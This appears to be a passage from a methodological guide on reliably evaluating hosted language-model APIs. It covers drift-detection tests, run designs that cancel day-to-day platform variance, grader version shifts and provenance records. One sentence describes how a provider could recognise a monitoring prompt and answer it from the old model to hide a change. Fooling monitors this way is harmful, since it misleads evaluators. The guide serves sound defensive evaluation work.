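Every method requires response caches to be off, because a cache would answer hourly requests for the same letter with a stored response.

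### Allowing for repeated tests

Frequent checks give chance more opportunities to cause a false alarm. If an evaluator tests once a day and treats any *p*-value below 0.05 as a change, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

$$1-0.95^{30}=79\%$$

If the number of checks is known in advance, the evaluator can divide the 5% threshold by it. With 30 checks, a *p*-value would have to be below 0.0017 to count as evidence of a change. A permutation test then needs several thousand random splits, because 1,000 are too few to estimate such a small probability precisely.

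Control charts suit longer monitoring, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying one called CUSUM. It keeps a running total of how far each result lies above normal:

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t-0.5)$$

*z<sub>t</sub>* is the latest test statistic, measured in standard deviations above its baseline average. The total drifts back towards zero while the endpoint is stable. If the statistic rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the total grows by about 0.5 per check and passes an alarm threshold of 5 after about ten checks. With independent, normally distributed results, a false alarm would occur roughly once in 900 checks, or about every five weeks if they run hourly. The evaluator should not feed overlapping windows into the chart, because one unusual answer would then count many times.

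Other tests stay valid no matter when the evaluator stops. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) explains its test as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money. Each bet is fair, so if the claim is true, the bettor should not expect a profit. The probability that the money ever reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*. To limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole study to 5%, the evaluator raises an alarm when the money reaches 20.

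With a border input that gives A or B equally often, the evaluator could multiply the money by 1.6 after every A and by 0.4 after every B. The two multipliers average to 1, so the bet is fair. If the endpoint now always answers A, the money reaches 26.8 after seven answers. To catch a shift towards B as well, the evaluator can bet half the money each way, but then it takes eight identical answers to raise an alarm. The guarantee depends on knowing the old probabilities. If the true split was always 57–43, the bet on A makes a profit on average even when the endpoint hasn't changed, and 50 baseline answers cannot reliably distinguish that split from 50–50.

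Richter and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the old and new models the same prompts. They score each answer for a behaviour, such as toxicity, and a small neural network learns from earlier batches how to bet on a difference between the models' scores in the next one. Large winnings are evidence of a change, and the evaluator can set a tolerance so that very small shifts don't produce them. With the tolerance at zero, the test found nearly 80% of even the subtlest changes from fine-tuning within 2,000 prompts, and false alarms stayed below 5%. On a hosted service, the old model may no longer be available, so the evaluator would have to save that model's answers to hundreds of prompts in advance.

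Stability Monitor combines the results of successive fingerprints using related statistics called e-values, which allowed it to detect the small temperature change after 18 fingerprints. It compares each fingerprint with the same baseline until an alarm, then starts a new baseline. An unrepresentative baseline would distort every comparison made with it, so the first sample should be larger than the rest.

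### What an alarm means

An evaluator cannot tell from an alarm alone what changed. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm for an endpoint at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware company after a machine failed. B3IT's alarm at Together AI came from a much more serious change, to a different model.

An alarm also does not show whether benchmark scores changed. A method sensitive enough to detect one step of fine-tuning will often flag changes that have no measurable effect on accuracy.

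Some endpoints have no stable baseline. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's Kimi K2 endpoint set off an alarm, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, set off none. The alarms may have occurred because DeepInfra was spreading requests across different machines or software in varying proportions. Resetting the baseline after each alarm does not help with such an endpoint, and an evaluator who has a choice is better off with another provider.

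The absence of an alarm is also only limited evidence that nothing has changed. A provider could shorten answers at busy times without affecting the first token. A fault that affects only some requests is harder to detect. If it affects 16% of them, the average logprobs move by only 16% of the full shift, so it would have to change a typical logprob by more than 6 to reach the field study's threshold of 1.0. A fault limited to long prompts would not affect the monitoring prompt, which is the letter "x". Problems can also arise outside the endpoint. Claude Code's answers got worse in spring 2026 although, according to Anthropic, the API was unaffected. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the monitoring prompt and answer it from the old model, though Chauvin and colleagues think being caught would damage its reputation more than the change itself.

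### From an alarm to a benchmark rerun

The evaluator should start monitoring several days before the study, at both busy and quiet hours, and count how often the alarm goes off. Repeated alarms mean the threshold is too low or the endpoint is unstable. During this period, the evaluator should also save answers to a sentinel set, a small fixed group of prompts to resend throughout the study. The set should include some benchmark questions as well as the monitoring prompts. The evaluator should write down the alarm rule and the response to an alarm before seeing any results.

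After an alarm, the evaluator should first check the logs for a simple explanation, such as a different provider, model name, service tier or number of prompt tokens, and read the provider's changelog. The evaluator should then repeat the test with new answers, because the ones that set off the alarm may have been unusual by chance. The evaluator should fix the number of new answers in advance and compare them with the original baseline, not with the previous day's answers. Another test a day later will show whether the change has lasted. For border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues' four-day rule is safer.

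If the change is confirmed, the evaluator should rerun the benchmark questions in the sentinel set and compare the results question by question. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, 30 go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, so the score falls by 3 points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, an imbalance at least this large would occur about 4% of the time, so the fall is probably real but deserves a second run. If the numbers were 23 and 22, the service would have changed without visibly affecting the score. A sentinel set of 100 questions can reveal a large drop, but it can easily miss one of 3 points.

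The rerun questions should match the main evaluation. If the study tests agents or long documents, the rerun needs some of those tasks, since a change can affect them without affecting short questions. If scores changed, the evaluator can usually use the hourly record to find when the endpoint changed, to within about a day, and separate the answers collected before the change from those collected after.

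## Designing and analysing a run to separate platform effects

Monitoring catches large changes at an endpoint, but it can miss smaller disturbances, such as an afternoon of degraded service at one provider or a grader that has become slightly stricter. Evaluators can't prevent these, but they can arrange the run so that as many as possible affect every model equally, and calculate an error bar that allows for the rest.

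### Deciding what to estimate

The evaluator first has to decide whether the score should describe the model or the service as users experience it. If the model is the target, temporary problems at the provider are noise to average out, so the evaluator requests a fixed snapshot, sets generous limits and fills in missing answers. Those problems belong in a score that describes the service, and the run then has to copy a customer's settings and cover the hours when customers use the service.

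The next choice is whether to estimate accuracy on the fixed set of questions or on the wider population of similar questions. *New Report* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. Generalised accuracy needs a wider error bar because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

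Because platform effects can vary over time, the evaluator has to choose whether to estimate accuracy during one particular week or on a typical day. Someone who plans to use the model next month needs the typical-day figure. The days tested are then only a sample, so the error bar has to include the variation between days.

### Choosing the endpoint

Epoch AI considers the provider the largest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models. It suggests the developer's own service as a possible reference, but notes that such services often have weaker data security guarantees, which matters for a private benchmark. Providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so an evaluator who tests an open model soon after its release should try at least two endpoints.

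If each model runs at a different provider, the comparison mixes the two models with the two providers. Suppose the true scores are:

| | Provider 1 | Provider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 69% |
| Model B | 70% | 67% |

If model A scores 2 points higher than model B at either provider, but both models score 3 points higher at provider 1 than at provider 2, an evaluator who tests A at provider 2 and B at provider 1 will find B ahead by 1 point. No statistical method can correct this afterwards. Running both models at both providers separates the two effects. *Design and Analysis of Benchmarking Experiments for Distributed Internet Services* (Bakshy and Frachtenberg, 2015) describes a Facebook system that did this with the company's own computers, running two versions of a program on two groups of machines, then swapping the versions and repeating the test.

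Evaluators cannot move a closed model to another platform if only its developer hosts it. A comparison of two such models is therefore always a comparison of two services, and evaluators should describe it that way.

### Alternating the conditions

Finishing all the questions with one model before starting the next can produce false differences between the models. Abedi and Brecht (2017), in *Conducting Repeatable Experiments in Highly Variable Cloud Computing Environments*, demonstrated this with a month of hourly speed tests on computers rented from Amazon. They labelled 20 consecutive results "A" and the next 20 "B", although both came from the same test on the same type of machine. At some points in the month, the 95% intervals for A and B did not overlap. Common methods of this kind could report a 38% difference between two identical systems.

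Abedi and Brecht's remedy is to work in rounds. Each round tests every condition once, in a new random order. A fixed order of A, B, A, B is not enough, because some disturbances recur at regular intervals and could hit A every time. In a comparison of two hosted models, a round can be a single question:

1. Shuffle the questions, with a new order for each day.
2. For each question, choose at random which model receives it first.
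3. Send it to both models within a minute or so, with the same number of connections for each.
4. Save the round number with both answers.

Shuffling the questions keeps a temporary overload from distorting the comparison between subjects. If the benchmark file is sorted by subject and the service is overloaded for the first hour, only the first subject's score will suffer. For agent tasks that last hours, the evaluator can start both attempts at the same time.

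In *Duet Benchmarking*, Bulej, Horký and colleagues (2020) showed why it helps to take measurements close together in time. They compared the speed of two programs by running them side by side on one rented machine. The confidence intervals were on average 5 times narrower than with the standard method in one set of tests and 37 times narrower in another. Nearly all of the improvement disappeared when they shuffled the pairs so that each measurement was compared with one from a different moment, which showed that the improvement had come from disturbances that slowed both programs at once.

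Two hosted models share much less than two programs on one machine. They share the evaluator's network, harness and grader, and perhaps a gateway or a provider. Alternating between the models cancels disturbances in these shared parts, as long as they affect both models equally. It doesn't cancel problems that affect only one model, such as a server fault or heavy demand. Testing on more days averages out such problems if they are temporary. A permanent one, such as a provider's low limit on answer length, biases the comparison however long the run lasts.

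Alternation can also make the conditions affect each other, because they may warm each other's prefix cache or use up a shared rate limit. The evaluator can check for this by first running one model against itself under two labels. Bakshy and Frachtenberg call this an A/A test, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar check. If the difference is statistically significant in much more than 5% of such tests, the real comparison's error bar is too narrow.

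### Spreading the run over several days

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's accuracy averages 70%, but the service makes it vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The three months of GPT-4o answers to one physics question are compatible with anything from no variation to a standard deviation of about 3 points between time points.

If the evaluator tests A on Monday and B on Tuesday, each score includes the deviation of its own day. This adds √2 × 1.5 = 2.1 points of standard error to the difference. If the evaluator alternates A and B on the same days, the shared part cancels. With *D* days and a correlation of *r* between the two models' daily deviations, the remaining error from this source is

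$$1.5\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{D}}$$

If the deviations are identical (*r* = 1), alternation removes the error completely. If half of their variance is shared (*r* = 0.5), an error of 1.5 points remains after one day and 0.7 after five. If the deviations are unrelated, alternation does not reduce the error, but running for five days instead of one still reduces it from 2.1 points to 0.9.

Spreading the run also helps when there is only one model to test. For 500 questions, each answered once, the standard error is

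$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{500}+\frac{0.015^2}{D}}$$

This is 2.5 points if the evaluator collects all the answers on one day and 2.2 if they collect 100 a day for five days, which costs the same. The evaluator should assign questions to days at random, because otherwise a day of hard questions will look like a day when the service performed badly. Five weekdays leave out the weekend, so a claim about typical performance should be based on whole weeks of data, as *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) recommends.

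A sentinel set lets the evaluator compare results from different days. The evaluator sends it several times before the main run, once or twice a day during it, and several times afterwards. If the results before and after agree but those in the middle are lower, the service probably had a temporary fault. Without the final round, the evaluator could miss a change on the last day.

The set should consist of benchmark questions that the model gets right about half the time. Finding them requires a small pilot. The baseline should come from fresh answers, not from the pilot, because some questions will have scored near half in the pilot only by chance. With 50 questions, each answered ten times before and ten times after, the set will reliably reveal a fall in accuracy of about 9 percentage points.

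### Why more answers on one day don't help much

A simple statistical model shows what each part of the design contributes. It describes the score for the *k*th answer to question *q* on day *d* as a sum:

$$y_{qdk}=\mu+a_q+b_d+c_{qd}+e_{qdk}$$

Here *μ* is the overall accuracy, *a<sub>q</sub>* is how much easier or harder the question is than average, and *b<sub>d</sub>* is how much better or worse the whole service does that day. *c<sub>qd</sub>* covers changes that affect particular questions on particular days, such as a lower limit on answer length, which lowers accuracy only on questions that need long answers. The residual *e<sub>qdk</sub>* is sampling noise.

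Each term has its own variance, called a variance component. If all *Q* questions run on each of *D* days, with *K* answers per question per day, the standard error of the average score is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{Q}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{QD}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{QDK}}$$

Suppose the components are 0.12 for questions, 0.01 for question-by-day and 0.08 for the residual. The day component is 0.015², or 0.000225. It makes up only about 0.1% of the variance of a single answer, but it is the only one that more questions cannot reduce. For 500 questions, the standard errors in percentage points are:

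| Design | Answers | Error for similar questions | Error for these 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question once, all on one day | 500 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Each question once, 100 a day for five days | 500 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Each question ten times on one day | 5,000 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Each question once a day for ten days | 5,000 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

The last column concerns benchmark accuracy, so it leaves out the question component. In both columns, 5,000 answers from one day are no better than 500 answers spread over five days.

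All the answers from one day share the same *b<sub>d</sub>*, so together they provide only one observation of the service. If the service was 2 points below its average that day, the shortfall affects all 5,000 answers, and their agreement with each other makes the wrong figure look precise. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies similar reasoning to experiments on language models, counting each independently started session as one experimental unit, however many items it contains.

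Bakshy and Frachtenberg found the same structure in Facebook's speed tests. Each restart of the software shifted the results by an amount that lasted until the next restart. They also measured how little repetition adds. If a share *ρ* of the variance lies between requests, repeating each request *T* times multiplies the variance of the average, compared with the same number of different requests, by

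$$1+(T-1)\rho$$

In the example above, *ρ* is 0.12 / 0.21 = 0.57, so ten answers to one question provide about as much information as 1.6 answers to different questions. For most of Facebook's busiest pages and services, *ρ* was between 0.8 and 0.97, so repetition added even less information.

### What published guidance leaves out

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises evaluators who collect several answers per question to average them within each question, then calculate the standard error from the question averages. Treating all the answers as independent makes the error bar too small. Related questions, such as several about one passage, need a similar correction, which tripled the standard error on one reading test.

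Miller also recommends comparing models question by question. With *s<sub>i</sub>* as the difference between the two models' scores on question *i*, the standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s_i)}{n}}$$

This is smaller than the usual error for two separate averages because both models tend to find the same questions hard. If the two models' scores vary equally, with a correlation of 0.5 and no noise in the answers, pairing halves the variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that pairing can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller. But the requirements are still large. In Miller's example, each model's question scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the variance halved, Miller's formula then requires about 730 questions to detect a 3-point difference reliably, even when there is no sampling noise at all. With 198 questions, the size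 of GPQA-Diamond, and one answer each, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 12.9 points. Ten answers each reduce it to 6.8. (Miller's printed figures are about 970 questions, 13.2 points and 7.5 points, because the paper puts the reduction in variance at a third instead of a half.)

Miller's formulas have no term for the day, so they are correct only if the service is stable or the claim concerns the day of the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that when an analysis omits a source of variance, the interval narrows around a slightly wrong value as the sample grows. In data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, nominal 95% intervals based on one grader and one prompt contained the target only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons. Messing studied graders and prompts, but the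 same arithmetic applies to days.

Many leaderboards publish even narrower intervals because they count only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. Messing advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, none of the 16 pairs were separated.

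### Analysing only a few days

In principle, standard software can estimate all the variance components with a mixed model, which treats questions and days as random samples from larger groups. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the same use in defence testing, where a system's performance varies over a few days of trials. When the evaluator compares two models, the model-by-day term is the important one, because a daily shift that affects both models equally cancels out of the comparison. In the R package lme4, a suitable formula is `score ~ model + (1 + model | question) + (1 + model | day)`.

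Running an evaluation for only a few days gives a very imprecise estimate of how much results vary from day to day. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, estimated a variance of 0.077 from three models in simulated data, with a confidence interval of 0.020 to 4.136. With five days, even if each daily average were measured perfectly, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

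With so few days, a simpler calculation is often better. Suppose the evaluator alternates two models on 100 new questions a day for five days, and A's daily lead is −2, 9, 3, 7 and −2 points. These five values give an average lead of 3 points with a standard error of 2.3. The multiplier for a 95% interval with five values is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval runs from −3.3 to 9.3. This interval includes variation from the questions, the days and the random draw. The results are therefore compatible with no lead at all, although a table of averages would show A ahead.

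### When the service changes in the middle of a run

If monitoring raises an alarm on the sixth day of a ten-day run and a second test confirms it, the evaluator should split the data at the time shown in the monitoring record and set aside answers from the hours when the change may have been under way. The evaluator should not use the benchmark scores to choose the split, because noisy scores will show a drop somewhere even if the service has not changed.

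The next step is to compare scores on the same questions before and after the suspected change. If each question ran on only one day, the questions before the change differ from those after it, and the evaluator has to rerun a random sample of the earlier ones. Using several days on each side reduces the error from day-to-day variation. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, comparing one day before with one day after adds a standard error of 2.1 points to the difference.

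A locally run control, like the one in the proposed time-of-day experiment, shows whether something other than the service moved the score. Its software must stay unchanged, and it has to answer the same questions through the same harness and grader. Suppose the endpoint falls from 71% to 66% and the control from 58% to 57%. The adjusted change is

$$(66-71)-(57-58)=-4\text{ points}$$

The calculation assumes that, without a change at the provider, the endpoint's score would have moved by the same number of points as the control's. That would be wrong if, for example, the grader had become stricter about long answers and the hosted model wrote much longer ones than the control. A good control therefore resembles the hosted model in its scores and its style of answering. The adjusted figure still includes the effect of any temporary problems at the provider, so it measures a change in the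 service, not necessarily an update to the model.

Subtracting the control's change in score from the endpoint's adds the control's noise to the result. Suppose a test has 500 questions. At the endpoint, 45 answers change from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. In the control, 30 change from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right.

| Estimate of the change | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
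| Endpoint alone | −5 | −8.1 to −1.9 |
| Minus a control run once in each period | −4 | −8.3 to +0.3 |
| Minus a control run ten times in each period | −4 | −7.3 to −0.7 |

The last row assumes that the control's average change is still 1 point. With only one control run, a fairly clear fall becomes uncertain. Local runs need only computing time, so the control is worth repeating until its noise is small compared with the endpoint's.

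Which results to publish depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. A score for one version of a model should use only results from the period when the endpoint served that version. A score for the service should cover the periods before and after the update, but separate figures are more useful than one average. Tschisgale and Wulff point out that an average across different periods depends on the sampling window, so a run that started two days later would give a different answer. If the evaluator alternated between models A and B, dropping the rounds after the update for both keeps the comparison fair, which is impossible if A ran in the first week and B in the second.

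### When the grader changes

Many benchmarks use a second model to grade answers, and some, such as tau-bench, use one to play the customer. Epoch AI notes that the choice of this second model can affect scores considerably. If it runs on a hosted service, it can also change without notice. A grader that becomes stricter partway through an evaluation makes every model tested afterwards look worse.

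*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports that one small set of eight saved Gemini answers averaged 0.0, 8.0 or 10.0 out of 10, depending on which of three versions of the judge marked them.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several models score the same research proposals. Newer graders were not consistently stricter. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on a test set of 48 proposals, while Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different justification for each. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 calls on fixed examples before anyone adopts a new grader, with a different response to each result:

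- If the grader no longer separates good work from bad, don't use it.
- If the order of the examples has changed by more than the usual noise, regrade everything with the new grader or keep the old one.
- If only the average has moved, adjust the scores.

Adjustment has limits. On proposals not used to fit it, the two GPT versions still disagreed about which passed in 19% of cases, down from 33% before adjustment.

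The simplest protection, at no extra cost, is to save all the answers and grade them together at the end, in random order and with the model names removed. A change in the grader then can't affect only one model's or one week's answers. To compare this month's model with last month's, the evaluator should regrade last month's saved answers too. This doesn't work for a simulated customer, because what it says affects the rest of the conversation. In that case, the safest choice is to run the customer on an open model with fixed weights on the evaluator's own machine.

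To detect grader changes during a run, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the grader repeatedly score a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. Because the answers are fixed, a shift in their scores can come only from the grader. Li simulated a switch from one Gemini model to another, using 200 fixed answers and one extra grading for every five new items. The method detected the switch in 60 of 60 runs on one data set and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 fixed answers and one grading in 20, it detected only 4 of 60 on each.

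Li's method never attributed this switch to the tested system, partly because the new grader was more lenient and the main alarm responded only to falling scores. A second test was harder because new instructions made the grader harsher. With the longest waiting period before a verdict, the method identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first data set and in all 120 on the second. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after each new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs on the first data set when nothing had changed.

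### What to keep on a small budget

Most of these precautions reorder requests without adding any. An evaluator limited to 300 questions per model can still shuffle them, send each one to both models at the same time, run 100 on each of three days at different hours, and grade everything at the end. Running a sentinel set of 20 questions at the start and end of each day adds 120 requests per model. A local control and a second endpoint are the first things to leave out, unless the claim depends on them.

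When the budget is small, asking the same question again is usually a poor use of calls while unused questions remain. In Messing's simulations with MMLU, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls for more questions and, later, more prompts. Repetition is worthwhile when the benchmark has few questions or the claim is about consistency.

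Which precautions matter most depends on the claim:

| Claim | Most important precautions |
|---|---|
| One model is a few points better than another | Alternation, the same questions for both, several days, grading together |
| A model scores a certain percentage | A second endpoint or a trusted reference, several days |
| A model has become worse since last month | The same questions in both periods, a local control, regraded old answers |
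| One service is faster | Alternation over a full week, matched cache settings and service tiers |
| One service is more reliable | A full week, realistic retries, failures kept in the score |

Day-to-day variation with a standard deviation of 1.5 points can easily reverse a 2-point lead, but it can't explain a 20-point one. Large gaps more often come from refusals, cut-off answers or a setting that never reached the model. An evaluator who finds a large gap should read a sample of the raw answers before paying for more days of testing.

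## Recording and publishing what was tested

Evaluators can read the raw answers only if the harness saved them. Anyone who wants to check or reuse the score later also needs to know which service produced the answers and how the evaluator called it.

In September 2025, Facchini asked several companies' models how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university (*Auditing a Moving Target*, 2026). The answers from the snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` averaged €16,950 more for founders from elite universities. A year later, the gap under the same model name was €12,966, and the overall pattern of preferences had changed significantly. A repeat five weeks after that closely matched the second result, which was therefore probably not a fluke, though the first might have been. Because the 2025 responses included no record of which model had answered, Facchini could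 not say what caused the change.

### What to record

| Item | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model name requested and model name returned | Shows whether the evaluator used an alias, and may reveal that another model answered |
| Backend fingerprint, if the service offers one | May show which snapshot an alias pointed to |
| Gateway, provider, region and service tier | Companies can serve the same weights differently |
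| Time of each request, in UTC | Lets the reader match answers to changelogs and incident reports |
| Request identifier | Lets the provider look for the request in its own logs |
| Settings sent and settings left out | An omitted setting takes the provider's default, which can change |
| Exact prompts, including system prompt and tool definitions | Lets the reader send the same request again |
| Full raw answers, with errors and stop reasons | Lets the reader rescore them and find refusals or cut-off answers |
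| Version of the harness and scoring code | Separates changes in the test from changes in the service |

Saving each request and response whole is the simplest way to capture most of this. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) did so for 4,320 calls, removing the secret account key and recording a run identifier, a timestamp, the delay and any connection error for each call. When a run was interrupted, its partial log was kept unchanged and the repeat got a new identifier. Storage is rarely a reason to save less, since 10,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each take up only about 80 megabytes.

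Many papers only partly record what they tested. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) saved the alias `gpt-4o` and the time of each call, but not the snapshot behind the alias, so a reader has to work it out from OpenAI's alias history. *ContextEcho* (2026) lists each model's identifier, provider and collection dates, but some of its results have no individual timestamps. If a model changed between those dates, nobody could tell which of those results came before the change.

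For open models, the record should also include the numerical precision. Ferrara recommends this in *The model you audit is not the model you ship* because quantised models can pass short safety tests and still be more biased in long answers.

Publishing the prompts of a private benchmark would spoil it, because developers could train on them. The evaluator can instead publish a hash of each prompt. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long question, but it lets the evaluator prove later that the text hasn't changed.

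### Two provenance statements

A provenance statement tells readers where the answers came from. This one is inadequate:

> We evaluated GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 through the OpenAI API in June 2026.

"GPT-4.1" could mean the alias or the dated snapshot, and a month is long enough for the service to change. The reader also can't tell how long answers were allowed to be or what happened to failed requests. A better statement, with invented figures, would be:

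> We sent each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions five times to `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` on OpenAI's own API, from a server in Frankfurt, between 09:00 UTC on 2 June and 17:00 UTC on 6 June 2026. We set temperature to 0 and the maximum answer length to 4,000 tokens, and left all other settings at their defaults. Three of the 990 requests failed after five retries, and we left them unscored. The other 987 responses all listed the model name we had requested. Our repository contains every request and response, with request identifiers and backend fingerprints. We could not verify which weights or filters OpenAI used.

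### What returned names and fingerprints show

The last sentence of that statement matters because a returned model name is only the provider's assertion. It can reveal a model change that the provider declares, but it can't prove that the named model answered. *The name is not the model* compared two routes to a model that reported the same version. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged prompt. Refusals on the other route never cited it. The caller cannot tell whether the model invented the rule or a hidden layer of the service added it.

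OpenAI has offered a more detailed identifier, `system_fingerprint`, which is supposed to show which backend configuration handled a request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these values between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names from a single account with the same settings, so that only the time changed.

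Every model name returned many different fingerprints. The most stable, `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, returned 37 across 11,600 responses, and `gpt-4.1` returned 223. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of any model name's responses. An evaluator who records different fingerprints at the start and end of a run can therefore conclude almost nothing from the difference.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even dated snapshots do not refer to a stable system, which goes somewhat further than their data. They define a name as unstable when it leads to materially different configurations, but they measured changes in a label whose exact meaning OpenAI has not published. They did not test whether answers or scores changed with it.

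Someone who saved only a model alias and a large collection of fingerprints may still be able to work out which snapshot they tested. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which is consistent with OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to the August version. But OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer Responses API.

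### Eight models, two version strings

In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (September 2026), Ren, Zhang and colleagues show how little an evaluator may be able to record. They tested whether changing one trait of a simulated user, such as appetite for risk, also changes unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. For the main data set, they collected 26,880 answers from each of eight hosted models.

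The researchers found that the services returned a version string for only two of the eight models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6. They accessed both through commercial gateways, so an intermediary relayed even those strings. For the other six models, the only evidence of which version was tested is the name requested and the dates of access.

Ren and colleagues later lost their original access to six of the eight models and ran a follow-up experiment through other gateways. Because some of these gateways offered different controls over reasoning, the researchers rightly did not attribute differences from the earlier results to changes in the models. However, they anonymised the commercial gateways, so readers can't send requests through the same ones.

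The saved data for the model MiMo-V2.5-Pro indicate that reasoning was on, but the program's default was off. Ren and colleagues had not saved the options they started the program with, so they can't determine whether reasoning was on for individual answers. They could easily have avoided this gap by saving the launch command.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Evaluators can record only what providers disclose. The Silent Updates Scorecard, published by Abraham and Bucknall in August 2026, rates nine developers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, model retirement and safety evaluations. It rates seven hosting companies on a separate list of four criteria.

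One person scored every company from public documents and ordinary API access, and saved a source passage and access date for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies again. Nobody therefore knows how often two raters would have agreed. Some results for the nine developers were:

| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
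| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety evaluations | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request a fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| A changelog that describes changes in existing models' behaviour | 3 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Safety evaluations that name the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the served model is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

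Developers scored between 8 (Meta) and 23 (OpenAI) points out of 37, with an average of 16.4. The exact ranking means little, since Cohere comes second on points but first on percentage because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives safety results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The report does not specify which dated snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to identifying the snapshot it tested. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some results are the highest scores from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

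The zero in the last row depends on a strict reading of the Scorecard's question, which is whether an outsider can map the API model to a published evaluation. Anthropic arguably allows this for some of its results, since it names the snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall gave it no point because outsiders cannot check that the weights, system prompt and filters match. By that standard, no developer could earn the point without something like the technical remedies described below.

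The hosts' scores also don't reflect an important difference between their deployment identifiers. Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria, and only Together AI met the one about disclosing precision, so at least five got credit for fixed deployment identifiers. That criterion accepts any identifier the host documents as immutable, but only Replicate calculates one from the deployment's contents.

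*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a workshop paper at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, reached a similar conclusion. It reviewed the public documents of seven developers and six hosts and found none that fully connected a published safety evaluation to the served system. Its subject and chain-of-custody test are so close to the Scorecard's that the two results should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

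The workshop paper adds four small experiments on live services. They covered safety responses that redirect the user without refusing, differences between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one deployment, and changes over 30 days under deterministic settings. Behaviour varied in all four, but the paper does not attribute the differences to particular causes. Background variation could explain some of the 30-day changes.

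### A test kit that comes with the paper

Authors could give readers a way to check whether the service has changed since publication. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper from 2026, proposes that the conference require a "drift-audit artifact" whenever a paper's main claims depend on a hosted model. It would have three parts:

- a small set of probes for behaviour that should stay the same, such as producing a valid data format, calling the right tool or refusing a certain request
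- provenance data in a form that software can read
- a script that repeats the probes and reports differences, at a limited cost

The paper predicts, but does not show, that this would make replications more consistent and make it quicker to find out why a result no longer reproduces. A trial could test both predictions.

Cost is a minor objection to rerunning short probes but a serious one for agents. At $12 per million tokens, rerunning 100 probes that use 500 tokens each costs 60 cents, while rerunning 100 agent tasks that use two million tokens each costs $2,400. An artifact for an agent paper would therefore have to test only a few tasks or individual steps.

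Model retirement is harder to work around. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. By 1 June 2026, Google and Mistral had each retired one, and Together AI had removed a third from the service Facchini used. OpenAI will shut down the fourth in January 2027. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice, although their general policy is to give six. Once a model is gone, the script can only return an error. The saved answers are then the only evidence, and readers can rescore them but not collect new ones.

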